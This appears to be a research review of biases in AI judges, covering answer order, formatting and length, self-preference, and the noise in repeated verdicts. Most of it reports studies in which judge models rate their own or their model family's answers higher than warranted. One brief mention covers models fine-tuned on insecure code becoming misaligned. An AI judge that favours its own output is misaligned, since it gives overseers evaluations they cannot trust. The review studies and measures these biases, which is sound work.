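In the abstract, Soumik calls style bias the dominant bias. Each judge compared 50 answers in markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same content in plain prose. When the markdown answer always came first, the judges' preference for it ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. After a revision added copies of the pairs in swapped order, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Averaging the scores Soumik lists by topic gives 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

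Some of this preference for markdown may be reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and had no preference for creative writing, where headings and bullets are less useful. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45).

Soumik concludes that style bias far exceeds position bias, which was at most 0.04. However, that figure comes from pairs of identical answers, which any competent judge can recognize as ties. The style pairs are a harder test, and the change after swapping the answers shows roughly how much order mattered. If GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with markdown first and averaged 0.10 over both orders, it must have scored −0.56 or lower with markdown second. It would then have mostly picked whichever answer came first. By the same reasoning, order and formatting affected Llama's verdicts about equally, while formatting affected those of the two Gemini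 models and Claude much more than order did. The GPT-4o estimate is the least certain, again because of the probable rerun.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whether formatting or answer order had the larger effect also depended on the judge. They rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had the more attractive formatting. This overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, more than twice the share overturned by swapping the order of the answers. It overturned 22.4% of Qwen3-8B's, about half the share overturned by swapping the order.

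### Judges, tasks and information

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test for length. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one, then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13.0% for Kimi-K2, 30.5% for o4-mini, 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge. The ranking differed from that in the order test, where o4-mini had done much better than Kimi-K2.

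This test can't detect a preference for short answers, because the researchers always shortened the better answer. It also depends on another AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept a pair only if Gemini still preferred the better answer after the rewriting, and just 291 of the 500 length pairs passed, the fewest for any bias they filtered this way. Either the rewriting often changed the quality of the answers or Gemini was swayed by length.

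The size of the effect also depends on the task. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one data set and 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations from another. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for each answer's position and the model that wrote it. It didn't control for medical quality, so longer answers may have ranked higher partly because they were better.

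The summaries experiment tried to remove differences in length by having each model revise its summary until it was close to 10% of the article's length. This reduced the average gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. The longer summary then won 57% of the decided pairs, down from 74%, so length, or the extra content that came with it, explains much of the original advantage. A one-word difference is unlikely to affect a judge's choice, so the remaining advantage probably has another source.

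Judges that seem to favour longer answers may be favouring more informative ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o, without seeing the image, marked the more informative answer in each pair. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points more accurate when people preferred that answer than when they preferred the other one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 40.6 points. After the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers, the gaps fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini. The judges often chose an answer with more detail even when the detail contradicted the image.

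Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but their experiment shows only that the preference for detail doesn't depend on length alone. To show that informativeness causes length bias, they would have to equalise the information and find that the preference for length disappears. The result is still a warning about length corrections, which can leave a judge just as likely to reward confident, detailed mistakes.

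### Claims that survive a change of judge and measure

The best test on ordinary answers is to compare the judge's preference for length with that of people who read the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, does this. On average, its judges favoured longer answers 4.7 points more than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini (+11.3) and Llama 3.3 70B (+9.9), while Qwen2.5-7B (−1.9) and Phi-4-mini (−2.0) favoured length slightly less than people did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) also used pairs that people had rated as ties, and found the same tendency in every judge of spoken answers it tested. Using ties removes most of the difference in quality, though the longer answer may still be slightly better.

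The finding that longer answers tend to win therefore holds up well across summaries, medical answers, speech and several languages, with the doubtful MT-Bench correlations as the main exception. Many judges overvalue length, but not all do. An average of 4.7 points is far from the 91.3% failure rates of 2023, although the tests are too different to measure a trend. The general claim that AI judges prefer padding doesn't hold, because Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the unpadded answers by a wide margin.

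Length bias may also matter less for a ranking than for single verdicts. *AudioJudge* reports that system rankings held up, with a rank correlation above 0.9, because the bias mainly affected close pairs and didn't favour particular models. On a leaderboard where some models write much longer answers than others, length bias does favour particular models.

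## Self-preference: four earlier studies rerun with a control

Researchers can't change who wrote an answer while keeping everything else the same, as they can when they swap the order of two answers. They therefore have to compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with, for example, people's verdicts, other judges' verdicts, or the same judge's verdicts on other models' answers. The choice of comparison can change the result from very strong self-preference to none for the same model on the same data.

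### Self-preference and self-recognition

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They could not determine from this whether judges favour themselves.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate requests which was better and which it had written.

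The study could detect self-preference without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each compare a GPT-4 summary with a GPT-3.5 summary. If both judge quality the same way, and GPT-4 prefers its own summary with 70% confidence, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with 30%, and the two figures add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the sum was above 100%, so the models disagreed, each leaning towards its own work. But a model may lean this way because it writes the kind of summary it rates highly, not because it recognises the summary as its own.

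GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further) on summaries of 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. A fine-tuned model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. The judges slightly preferred the originals, so fine-tuning had not simply made the summaries better. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line.

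Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. It would also appear if a model answered "which summary is yours?" by picking the one it preferred. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models did this with a different set of prompts, picking the answer they judged best regardless of who had written it. Newer models also seem to be poor at recognising their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to say whether they had written a given text. Most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no, and they did little better than chance at naming the author.

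### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model's answers often deserve to win, so a judge that prefers its own answers may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for this with gold labels, which are outside verdicts that serve as the standard. Their gold labels came from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

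$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Here δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ converts the total into a probability of winning. In practice, the score is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, even though the comparison with Llama's verdicts suggested self-preference. However, the gold labels also come from AI judges. On a sample of 100 questions, they agreed with human verdicts 74% of the time, which is not very high given that chance agreement is about 50%.

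A judge can have a high DBG score without preferring its own answers. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, it gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the gold judges prefer its answers on 8% of the questions, its DBG score is 50 − 8 = 42 percentage points. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a similar score, 41.7 points, and Qwen2.5-14B had only 2.1. Small models therefore appeared to be the most biased, and Chen and colleagues recommended larger models as judges.

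### Swapping in another model's inferior answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for this problem. A judge that got a question wrong probably also finds it hard to judge answers to it, so if it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may be guessing. Checking the verdict against gold labels shows that it is mistaken, but not whether the judge would have made the same mistake about a wrong answer it didn't write.

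The control has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge J gave a worse answer than a reference model R. For mathematics, this means that J was wrong and R was right. For open-ended questions, gold judges decide.
2. Measure the probability that J votes for its own answer over R's, averaged over both orders.
3. Find another model, K, whose answer to the same question was also worse than R's. Put it in the place of J's answer and measure the probability again.
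4. Subtract the second probability from the first. If several models qualify as K, use their average.

As a formula, the self-preference d on one question is:

$$d = P(a_J \text{ over } a_R) - P(a_K \text{ over } a_R)$$

Here the three a's are the answers of J, K and R, and each P is the probability that J votes for the first answer over the second. If J votes for its own wrong answer with probability 45% and for K's wrong answer with probability 40%, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference. The researchers averaged this difference over all the questions and tested whether it was above zero.

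The rerun applied the control to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Panickssery and colleagues had studied news summaries, and Chen and colleagues had studied open-ended answers, truthfulness and translation. A separate study by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Mahbub and Feng had used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

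The paper reports how often each judge chose its own inferior answer and the difference that remains after the control. Subtracting one from the other gives the middle column of this table.

| Judge and dataset | Chose its own inferior answer | Chose another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
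| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On QuALITY, Qwen 2.5 7B chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own, while Llama 4 Scout had a modest preference for its own. Without the control, the two look about equally biased. Gemma 2 9B had a large preference for its own wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7, chose about at random, whoever had written the answer.

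The GPT-4 result needs more caution. It seems to overturn the finding of Panickssery and colleagues, and the differences for GPT-3.5 are also strongly negative. But the models that stood in for GPT-4 (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) are all newer. Their summaries could be judged worse than the reference and still be better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to vote for them more often. GPT-5 alone decided which summaries were inferior, and each of these results comes from only 59 to 173 examples.

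### What the 89.6% measures

The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract says that about half of the earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the bias remained. The introduction says that the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which means most of it disappeared.

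The results support the introduction. For each judge and dataset, the paper reports the percentage drop from the original rate to the controlled difference. For Llama 4 Scout, the drop from 35.3 to 6.5 is 81.6%. These drops average 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summarisation. Including the four summarisation results would raise the average to 93.5%.

Averaging the percentages is slightly odd here, because a judge with a negative difference counts as a drop of more than 100% (167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU). The underlying rates are easier to interpret. Across the 50 results, judges chose their own inferior answers 38.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 34.0% of the time. The remaining self-preference is 4.8 points, or about an eighth of the original rate. The difference is significantly above zero in 28 of all 54 results, so about half of the individual findings hold,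 mostly in a much weaker form.

It is less clear that the rest should be called uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges' votes were about as uncertain when they judged another model's inferior answer as when they judged their own. But a judge can also assign high probability to a wrong answer, and it will then vote for that answer whoever wrote it. The control shows that authorship doesn't explain most of these mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish guesses from confident errors.

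### Larger models and the remaining preference

After the control, self-preference grows with model size. On MMLU, the difference for the Qwen 2.5 models rises steadily from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. On AlpacaEval, it is about zero for the three smallest Qwen models and 9.2 points for the 14B model, the reverse of their order by DBG score. The orders can differ because the DBG score measures the error in a judge's overall win rate for itself, and a large model has few inferior answers to overrate. The controlled difference measures how much a judge favors its own answer when that answer is inferior.

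A large model could still prefer its own answers simply because it reaches the same conclusion when judging. A judge that works out the answer as C will prefer its own wrong answer C to another model's wrong answer B. So the researchers repeated the test using only models that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and exam questions, the difference was still 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. For the other eight judges it was zero or negative. Those three judges therefore favour something about how their own answers are written or argued, and this is the paper's best evidence for real self-preference.

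Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had reported that self-preference falls when judges reason step by step before voting. The researchers tested this too. They call the evidence limited and describe a rise on MMLU. The uncontrolled rates did rise there for four of five judges, but the controlled difference fell for all five. It fell in 11 of 15 comparisons overall, though on mathematics it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The tests with reasoning used many more questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those from the tests without it.

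### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

All the judges in the rerun are now old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores out of 10 differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, whichever was shown first. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

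Eight judges favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three showed little preference either way, so the claim that AI judges favour their own answers was false for 12 of the 20. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4% (+0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself most, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2% (−0.229).

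A score near zero did not always mean that the judge was fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders 0.7% of the time, and it chose the designated answer in the baseline just as rarely. It nearly always chose based on the order of the answers, which left no room for any other preference to show.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general style preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes in them will choose its own answers over plain ones. In the baseline, the answer with bullet points is the designated one only about half the time, so the preference cancels out there but remains in the judge's score for its own answers. The positive scores could therefore come from a preference for a style that other models share. The definition of equal quality is also loose, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average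 when they scored the same answer, about twice the allowed gap.

### The same medical answer, eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer instead of comparing different answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. The quality of the answer doesn't affect this difference, because every judge ranks the same text.

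All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest effect (2.94 places), followed by GPT-5.6 Terra (2.22), Gemini 3.7 Flash (1.24) and Claude Opus 5 (0.97). Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest (0.32). Removing the list of marking criteria made almost no difference. The average effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

The figure for Opus looks moderate only because it is near its maximum. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, for an average rank of about 1.04, while the other judges gave it an average rank of about 2.01. Even if Opus had ranked itself first every time, its score would have been only 1.01.

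Raw scores would have been misleading, because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still score other answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition.

The study also provides a clue about whether the "self" in self-preference matters. Judges ranked answers from their own family (their own and those of the other model from the same company) 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers say that they can't separate a judge's preference for itself from its preference for its sibling. However, a rough separation is possible if the family figure weights both equally. Let e be the preference for a judge's own answers and s the preference for its sibling's, both relative to the six judges from other families:

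$$\frac{e+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad e - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation contains s/7 because the sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the main measure. The solution is about 1.39 places for a judge's own answers and 1.16 for its sibling's. Most of the effect is thus a preference for the family, which fits a shared taste better than recognition of one's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) likewise treats family preference as a problem in its own right, and tests for it in panels whose judges never score their own answers. (Researchers can also test for a preference for the judge's own provider by comparing its verdicts with human votes.)

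No doctor has yet rated the answers, so it isn't known whether GPT-5.6 Sol's high ratings of its own answers or the other judges' lower ratings are more accurate. The study does show that changing the judge would change which model wins.

### Hiding the style and showing a label

If judges favour their own output mainly for its style, self-preference should disappear when the output shows no differences in style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements, such as a one-sentence description of a character or event, from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The models wrote nothing themselves, so the wording was the same for all of them. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the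 model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The judges scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6 (+1.09 points), but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores.

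There is a good reason to leave out two judges. A judge that gives everything a 6 also gives its own weak selections a 6, which the adjustment counts as favouritism. This is the coin-tossing problem with a constant score in place of random votes. With all ten judges included, a statistical model that let self-preference vary by judge also showed no significant average effect, but it showed large differences between judges.

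The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored about equally, half of them its own, and presented each one under two labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without any label, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both.

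The effect partly carried over to real text. On research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Naming the models had a different effect in the medical study. When the judges could see which model had written each answer, their self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names would not have reduced the bias. One possible reason for the difference is that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't necessarily connect that name with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

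### Filenames

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a weaker hint in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four documents by Popov from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

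Naming the judge's own family in the filename, rather than a rival, changed the average score by only −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. For Claude, large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Its own name lowered the score of a book chapter by 0.56 points and that of a text about chess by 0.49, but raised the score of a sample exam answer by 0.75.

Popov then had three models from the same companies write 90 texts and gave them to the judges under eight filenames. With a neutral filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the writer's quality. Gemini scored its family's texts 0.55 higher, and Claude scored its family's 0.28 lower. The filename mattered less than the text itself. The effect of an own-family filename on own-family texts was 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for the other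 two.

One limitation is that the judges saw the filename in the prompt, because the service Popov used truncated the names of uploaded files. In a small check with Claude, uploading the file instead changed both the scores and the effect of the label.

### Which judges favour themselves

The three studies of newer judges that used real text measured self-preference on different scales, but the signs of their results can be compared. A positive number means the judge favoured its own answers (or, in Popov's experiment, answers from its own model family).

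| Family | Yang and colleagues (share of pairs) | *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (places out of eight) | Popov (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | not tested | GPT-5.6 Sol +2.94, GPT-5.6 Terra +2.22 | GPT-6.1 Sol +0.34 |
| Gemini | not tested | Gemini 3.7 Flash +1.24, Gemini 3.1 Pro +0.68 | Gemini 4 Argon +0.55 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5 −0.23 | Opus 5 +0.97, Sonnet 5 +0.65 | Sonnet 5.5 −0.28 |
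| Qwen | Qwen3-235B +0.09, its reasoning version +0.12 | Qwen 3.5 122B +0.73, Qwen 3.8 27B +0.32 | not tested |

Every GPT, Gemini and Qwen judge in the table favours its own text. For Claude, the result varies by study. Each study used a different version of Claude, a different task and a different measure, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. It is too early to say whether Claude favours its own text in general.

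There is little evidence from newer judges for the stronger claim that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They seem to favour answers from models in the same family almost as much as their own, and seeing the authors' names doesn't strengthen the preference. Style is a more likely explanation. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Guessing may account for part of that score, but the fall is consistent with the finding that newer judges show no self-preference on average when the answers have no visible style.

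There is hardly any evidence that small and weak judges prefer their own answers. They often vote for their own bad answers, but no more often than for other models' bad answers. Replacing such a judge with a larger one improves accuracy but may introduce self-preference.

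## Repeated runs of the same judgment

The tests of order, length and authorship checked whether the verdict changed when something in the request changed. But a judge can also change its verdict when the request stays the same. How often repeated runs agree within one session, on one service, is a measure of this noise.

### Temperature and close calls

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates to which it assigns probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how much chance affects the choice. If a candidate has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

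$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to output its verdict, with a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At temperature 1 it outputs A in 60% of runs, and at temperature 0.5 in 69%. At temperature 0 it outputs A every time, because the model always takes the most likely token. If the probability of A were 0.95, the judge would output A in 99.7% of runs at temperature 0.5. Verdicts therefore change between runs mostly on close calls. They can vary more when the judge explains itself first, because chance also affects the words of the explanation, which can change the verdict.

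Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model, assigned to its verdicts when judging pairs of programs. On an easy pair with the correct program first, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of 1.0. On a hard pair with the correct program second, it gave the wrong verdict a probability of 0.562. Two randomly drawn verdicts on the hard pair would match only 51% of the time.

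Setting the temperature to 0 hides close calls by making a judge repeat the same answer. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". They had three small open models pick the best of five answers, 100 times per question. At temperature 0 the reliability coefficient was 1 for every judge, but at temperatures from 0.25 to 1 it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. When the same judges only had to mark answers right or wrong against an answer key, the coefficient was about 0.99. This contrast is more trustworthy than the individual values, because the coefficient (McDonald's omega) assumes numerical scores and the letters A to E have no natural order.

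### Three runs of three open models

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges on their own server, three times per item at a temperature of 0.6. The judges compared answers in 761 MT-Bench conversations and labelled about 5,200 summaries from the SummaC collection as consistent or inconsistent with the source text. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on the summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

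| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into a Qwen model) | 0.507 | 0.628 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.788 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Any two of its runs therefore agreed on at most 74% of them on average. Qwen 3 agreed with itself only slightly more than the human raters agreed with one another on the same conversations (alpha of 0.478).

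Some of the instability on the summaries may come from the prompt, which listed missing key points as a kind of inconsistency. Every summary leaves something out, so this probably created many borderline cases. Adding labelled examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the alphas by less than 0.02.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures give little support for their conclusion that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than one standard deviation between runs for any of the judges. Users who switch off sampling lose more by giving up the majority vote, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

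### Fifty runs per question

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is the most detailed study of repetition. It covers 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

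Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a question. (It is unrelated to the flip rate for swapped answers.) If a judge picks one answer 43 times and the other 7 times, the rate is 14%. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rates varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge had a rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question where its most common verdict was a tie.

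Yagubyan takes the average to mean that one verdict in seven would change on a second run. That estimate is too low, because the first run can also be the unusual one. For a question with a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Applied to each question's published rate, this formula gives an average disagreement rate of about 18% for both judges, or roughly one verdict in five or six.

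These figures may overstate noise because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers across the 50 runs, so the requests weren't identical and some flips may be order effects. This matters most for the results at temperature 0, where ten runs per question gave average flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes these flips to the provider's servers. But one question had a flip rate of 50%, which is what a judge that always picks the same position would produce if the order changed in half of the runs.

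The separate scores were noisy too. Yagubyan measured them with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if one answer scores 8 and another scores 9 in a single run each, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

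Yagubyan also describes a "pairwise-pointwise paradox", in which the judges often picked a clear winner although the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o-mini) or 0.36 points (GPT-4.1-mini). These results are compatible, because when nearly every score is a 9 or a 10, the scale has little room to show a difference that a direct comparison might reveal. After 50 runs, the difference between two average scores has a standard error of only about 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 is small but probably not noise. Without human labels, the study can't show whether the pairwise verdicts reflect a real difference in quality or a consistent bias.

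Both judges are small models from one provider, OpenAI, and Yagubyan names this as the main limitation. Each category also had at most four questions. Judgments on coding and reasoning questions looked less stable than those on knowledge questions, but the differences between categories weren't statistically significant for either judge.

### Judges of code

Zhao and colleagues tested repeat agreement on far more items, 5,352 pairs of code samples, but had each pair judged only twice. The pairs came from CodeJudgeBench, where tests have established which sample in each pair is correct. The judges had to choose one of the two, so chance agreement is 50%.

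| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (version not stated) | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |

Consistency depended as much on the task as on the judge. GPT repeated nearly all its verdicts on repairs, but on tests its agreement between runs was about 20 points above chance. Its agreement on tests fell from 87.8% for easy items to 62.4% for hard ones. Qwen3-4B's figures look better than they should, because it gave a valid verdict on only 44% of items and often wrote until it ran out of space. The researchers left the missing verdicts out of their accuracy figures, and probably out of these agreement figures too.

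The study also shows that repeat agreement can rise while accuracy falls. When the researchers added a note saying that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia, GPT's repeat agreement on tests rose from 69.9% to 81.6%, but its accuracy when the first answer was correct fell from 77.5% to 61.0%. The irrelevant note seems to have settled close calls that chance had previously decided, often wrongly.

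### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 looks so much steadier

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report much higher stability in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which studied whether models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To check its consistency, the researchers had it score 100 completions three times at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.977, and 94% of the completions received the same score all three times.

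Much of the gap between this ICC and Yagubyan's comes from the choice of items. Schreiber and Goldstein balanced their sample across low, middle and high scores. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 3, while Yagubyan's items had one of only about 0.7. If Yagubyan's items had a standard deviation of 3 and the same run-to-run variance of 0.36, the ICC would be 9 / (9 + 0.36), or 0.96, and the noisy GPT judges would look almost as reliable as Claude.

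Claude's scores also varied less in absolute terms, with a mean standard deviation of 0.09 points per completion. But only six of the 100 completions changed score at all, so the standard deviation for those six averaged about 1.5 points, as when two runs give a 2 and the third gives a 5.

The task probably helped keep the scores stable, since a sentence that ends with a threat to shoot someone is easier to place on a scale than two good answers are to rank. Temperature is a less certain explanation. Raising it to 0.3 changed Claude's scores by only 0.21 points on average, but Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test 0.6 or 1.0, the temperatures used for the less stable judges. For the GPT judges, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed 79% of the flips in one case and 43% in the other.

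Claude Haiku 4.5 does not seem unusually stable as a judge in general. In the MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues, also at temperature 0, its repeat agreement was only in the middle of the range. Its high ICC also does not measure whether another judge would agree. GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the same 100 completions differed from Claude's by 2.27 points on average.

### What a majority vote can repair

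Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce chance errors. Suppose one judge is right with probability 0.6 on each independent run, a second with probability 0.4, and a third is wrong every time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Runs | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
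| 11 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

Voting strengthens whatever the judge already leans towards, so it makes the second judge worse. It can't help the third, but the third would look best on repeat agreement, at 100% compared with 52% for each of the others.

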